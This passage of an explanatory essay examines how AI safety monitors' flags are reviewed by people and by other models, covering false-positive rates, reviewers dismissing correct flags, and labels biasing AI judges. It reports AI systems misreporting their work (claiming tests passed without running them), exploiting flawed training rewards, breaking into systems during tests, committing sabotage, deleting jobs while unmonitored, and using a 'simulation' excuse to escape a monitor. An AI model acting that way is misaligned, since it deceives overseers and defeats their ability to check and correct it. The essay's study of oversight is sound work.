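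After several Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar severity. That is 2.3 million flagged transcripts for each incident, though most of the flags were not strictly errors, because a web address is a sign of internet access. A person reading each flagged transcript for three minutes would have needed about 230 working years.

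Another search involved chats by contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters that block dangerous biology questions, for about 133 million exchanges. It also switched off the logging of flags, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later had an AI system check the saved transcripts. The system flagged 62, not counting red-teaming chats, in which testers deliberately ask for dangerous material. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in any of the 62, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. So either all the flags were wrong or the reviewers missed something.

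Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an indirect measure of false alarms in a public product. When a classifier flagged a biology question, users got an answer from a less capable model. An update intended to reduce false positives cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. If the new version still caught everything it should, at least about 85% of the earlier switches were false alarms.

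Bad behaviour is sometimes common, and flags are more trustworthy when it is. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used Claude Opus 5 to check real coding-agent sessions for overselling, such as an agent reporting that tests had passed when it had never run them. The judge flagged 34.7% of 4,788 public sessions, but called only 1.8% severe.

The base-rate problem also applies to the severe cases. If the judge caught 90% of them and wrongly called 1% of the other sessions severe, a measured rate of 1.8% would mean a true rate of 0.9%, and more than half of the severe flags would be wrong. Transluce therefore had a second model argue that the agent was innocent whenever the judge called a session severe, and then decide whether to keep the verdict. Transluce also ran the judge on its own staff's sessions. The judge called only 0.1% of them severe, so its false-positive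 rate there can't have been much above 0.1%. If the rate was the same in the public sessions, only about one severe flag in 20 was wrong.

None of these accounts gives the share of flags that prove wrong after a proper investigation, the figure a reviewer most needs. GovAI judges the published information too thin for outsiders to assess the monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts written to contain harmful behaviour), but not how many of those flags survive the later filters. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which proves little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish four measures of coverage, speed and missed attacks, but a company could publish all four without revealing how many false alarms its reviewers read.

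### Which findings about people carry over?

Anthropic has reported direct evidence that human reviewers reject correct flags. The company uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the exercises in which a model learns by earning rewards, because some of them reward cheating. In August 2026, it said reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

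The cause is less certain, because Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and the reviewers may have been overloaded even if few of the flags were wrong. Flaws were also common. During a month-long freeze that spring, the company flagged more than 10% of its environments and reinstated them only after repairs. If 10% of environments are flawed, the monitor in the worked example, whose flags were right less than 1% of the time, would have flags that were right 91% of the time. A reviewer used to dismissing flags where problems are rare would make many mistakes here. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

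A monitor's known mistakes make it easier to reject its correct flags, which resembles the liar's dividend. This could benefit a team that wants to finish a project, or the monitored AI system itself if its explanation of its conduct sounds plausible. Anthropic found that one model's insistence that it was in a simulation would have led a monitor to treat its harmful actions as permitted. No one has tested whether reviewers dismiss more correct flags when a monitor has a worse record.

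Two or more people can investigate a disputed flag, which a viewer scrolling past a labelled photograph can't easily do. If an agent says it ran the tests, a reviewer can look for the command in the log. Transluce's judge similarly compares the agent's claims with the recorded output of its tools. This works better for claims about actions than for claims about motives, which the log doesn't record.

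The evidence on unflagged outputs is weaker. People put slightly more trust in unlabelled posts when other posts carry warnings, and developers might similarly relax about whatever a monitor passes. That would be largely justified with the monitor in the worked example, which leaves one deceptive output among about 99,000 unflagged ones, compared with one in 10,000 before the check. With the probe from *AgentDecept* at a 1% false-positive rate, eight would remain, or about one in 12,000. Developers would learn almost nothing from an output passing that check, and a developer who knew only that the probe had an index of 0.979 could easily overestimate what passing meant.

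Some outputs also go unflagged because no monitor read them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitor sampled only 0.2% of some internal traffic. On another occasion, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Companies know how much of their AI systems' output they monitor, but an employee working with an agent may not, and users of social networks have to guess how much of what they see has been checked.

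Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs can reveal that a monitor misses a common kind of misconduct, but it works badly for rare problems. Someone who reads 1,000 of the 99,000 outputs has only about a 1% chance of finding the single deceptive one. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand and chose a substantial minority of them by methods that didn't depend on the monitors' scores. It saw few important problems that the monitors had missed.

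No one seems to have tested whether people discount a model's true statements after a monitor flags them as deceptive. The experiments on wrongly labelled videos and headlines suggest that they would. A user who trusted the flag in the worked example would be rejecting an honest answer 99 times out of 100, which could be harmful if the answer warned of a security flaw. An honest model can also be wrong, so even a correct "not deceptive" verdict doesn't show that the answer is true.

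Reviewers have some advantages over the public: they see many cases, companies can train them, and they can get feedback, which viewers of labels almost never do. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people stopped following a bad assistant only when they learned the right answers. Companies could mix synthetic attacks into the review queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Adding 50 synthetic attacks to the 1,009 flags in the example would raise the share of flags worth catching from 0.9% to nearly 6%. GovAI recommends that companies report how many synthetic attacks reviewers escalate, and that number would measure the same skill if the attacks resemble real ones.

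Feedback on real cases is harder to provide. If Smith and colleagues are right, a reviewer who decides that a suspicious reply was only role-play may never find out whether she was correct. She could become more confident with experience without becoming more accurate.

Human review seems to help when a system sends people a short list of cases to check. Anthropic tested an automated auditor on three models it had trained to commit sabotage. The auditor surfaced one on its own, and a person found the evidence needed to catch the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Three models are too few for a general conclusion.

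### When another model reads the label

In a two-stage system, another AI model is often the first to read a flag. Several experiments have measured how labels affect AI judges, language models that developers use to grade text. Most used labels that name an author, so they provide only indirect evidence about warning labels.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged blog posts that the three had written. The posts carried no author's name, the right name or one of two wrong ones. Wrong names shifted the judges' votes by up to 50 percentage points and their quality ratings by up to 12. The name "Claude" raised a post's scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written it.

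Models also respond to labels that say whether work is their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) used a task in which judges could not recognise an author by style. Without labels, most judges seemed to prefer their own work, but this preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for quality and each judge's strictness. When labels were added, judges most commonly scored work higher if it was labelled as their own and lower if it was labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had produced it.

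AI evaluators, like people, seem to judge a text less favourably when it is labelled as AI-written. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), evaluators chose between passages by literary style. Swapping the labels so that the AI text carried the human author's name raised the share of people who chose it from 47.8% to 61.5%. AI evaluators also favoured text labelled as human, even when the labels were neutral ones such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

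Other studies found smaller or less consistent effects. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three language models to assess comments containing logical fallacies. People were more easily fooled when a label said that a human had written the comment, with or without AI help, while the models' judgements stayed comparatively stable. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that the effect depends on both the judge and the document. Claude scored a text about chess higher when it carried a rival model's name, but Gemini scored another text lower when it carried a rival's name.

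The task may partly explain the difference. A fallacy is visible in the comment itself, whereas the quality of a blog post is a matter of taste, so a label has more room to influence the verdict. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models also follow misleading cues when a question has a right answer.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) comes closer to the case of one monitor reading another's flag. It gave AI judges correct, reversed or placebo labels and measured what share of the change in their verdicts went in the direction of the label. With correct labels and the ordinary procedure, the share was 100% for every model, meaning that whenever a verdict changed, it moved towards the label. The judges may still have kept some verdicts that disagreed with the label. Asking for more structured reasoning reduced the effect in some conditions, and another procedure reduced it more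 consistently.

Warning AI judges that their evidence is incomplete doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested AI judges that used a record of changes to check whether documents were up to date. When the record had gaps, the judges missed errors that they had caught from the texts alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the missed errors again, and Claude recovered seven of the eight it had lost. But false alarms also returned, to about the level of judges who had only the texts. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to ignoring it, without weighing it case by case. General warnings about fake news similarly often lead people to doubt true and false stories alike. The test used only 24 pairs of documents, so its finer comparisons are uncertain.

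*Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) studied AI reviewers that screen cryptocurrency transactions for crime, and found that they tended to follow a risk score they had already seen. It cites an earlier finding that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore such a number removes its influence. The study therefore had the reviewer reach a verdict before seeing the score, instead of rewording the instructions.

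In the worked example, the order could matter more than the quality of the second model. If the second check is independent of the first, about ten wrong flags a day reach a person. If it repeats the first monitor's verdict half the time, about 505 do, and the share of flags that are correct drops from 45% to less than 2%. A reviewer who knew that two models had agreed on each flag would still have good reason to expect most of them to be correct.
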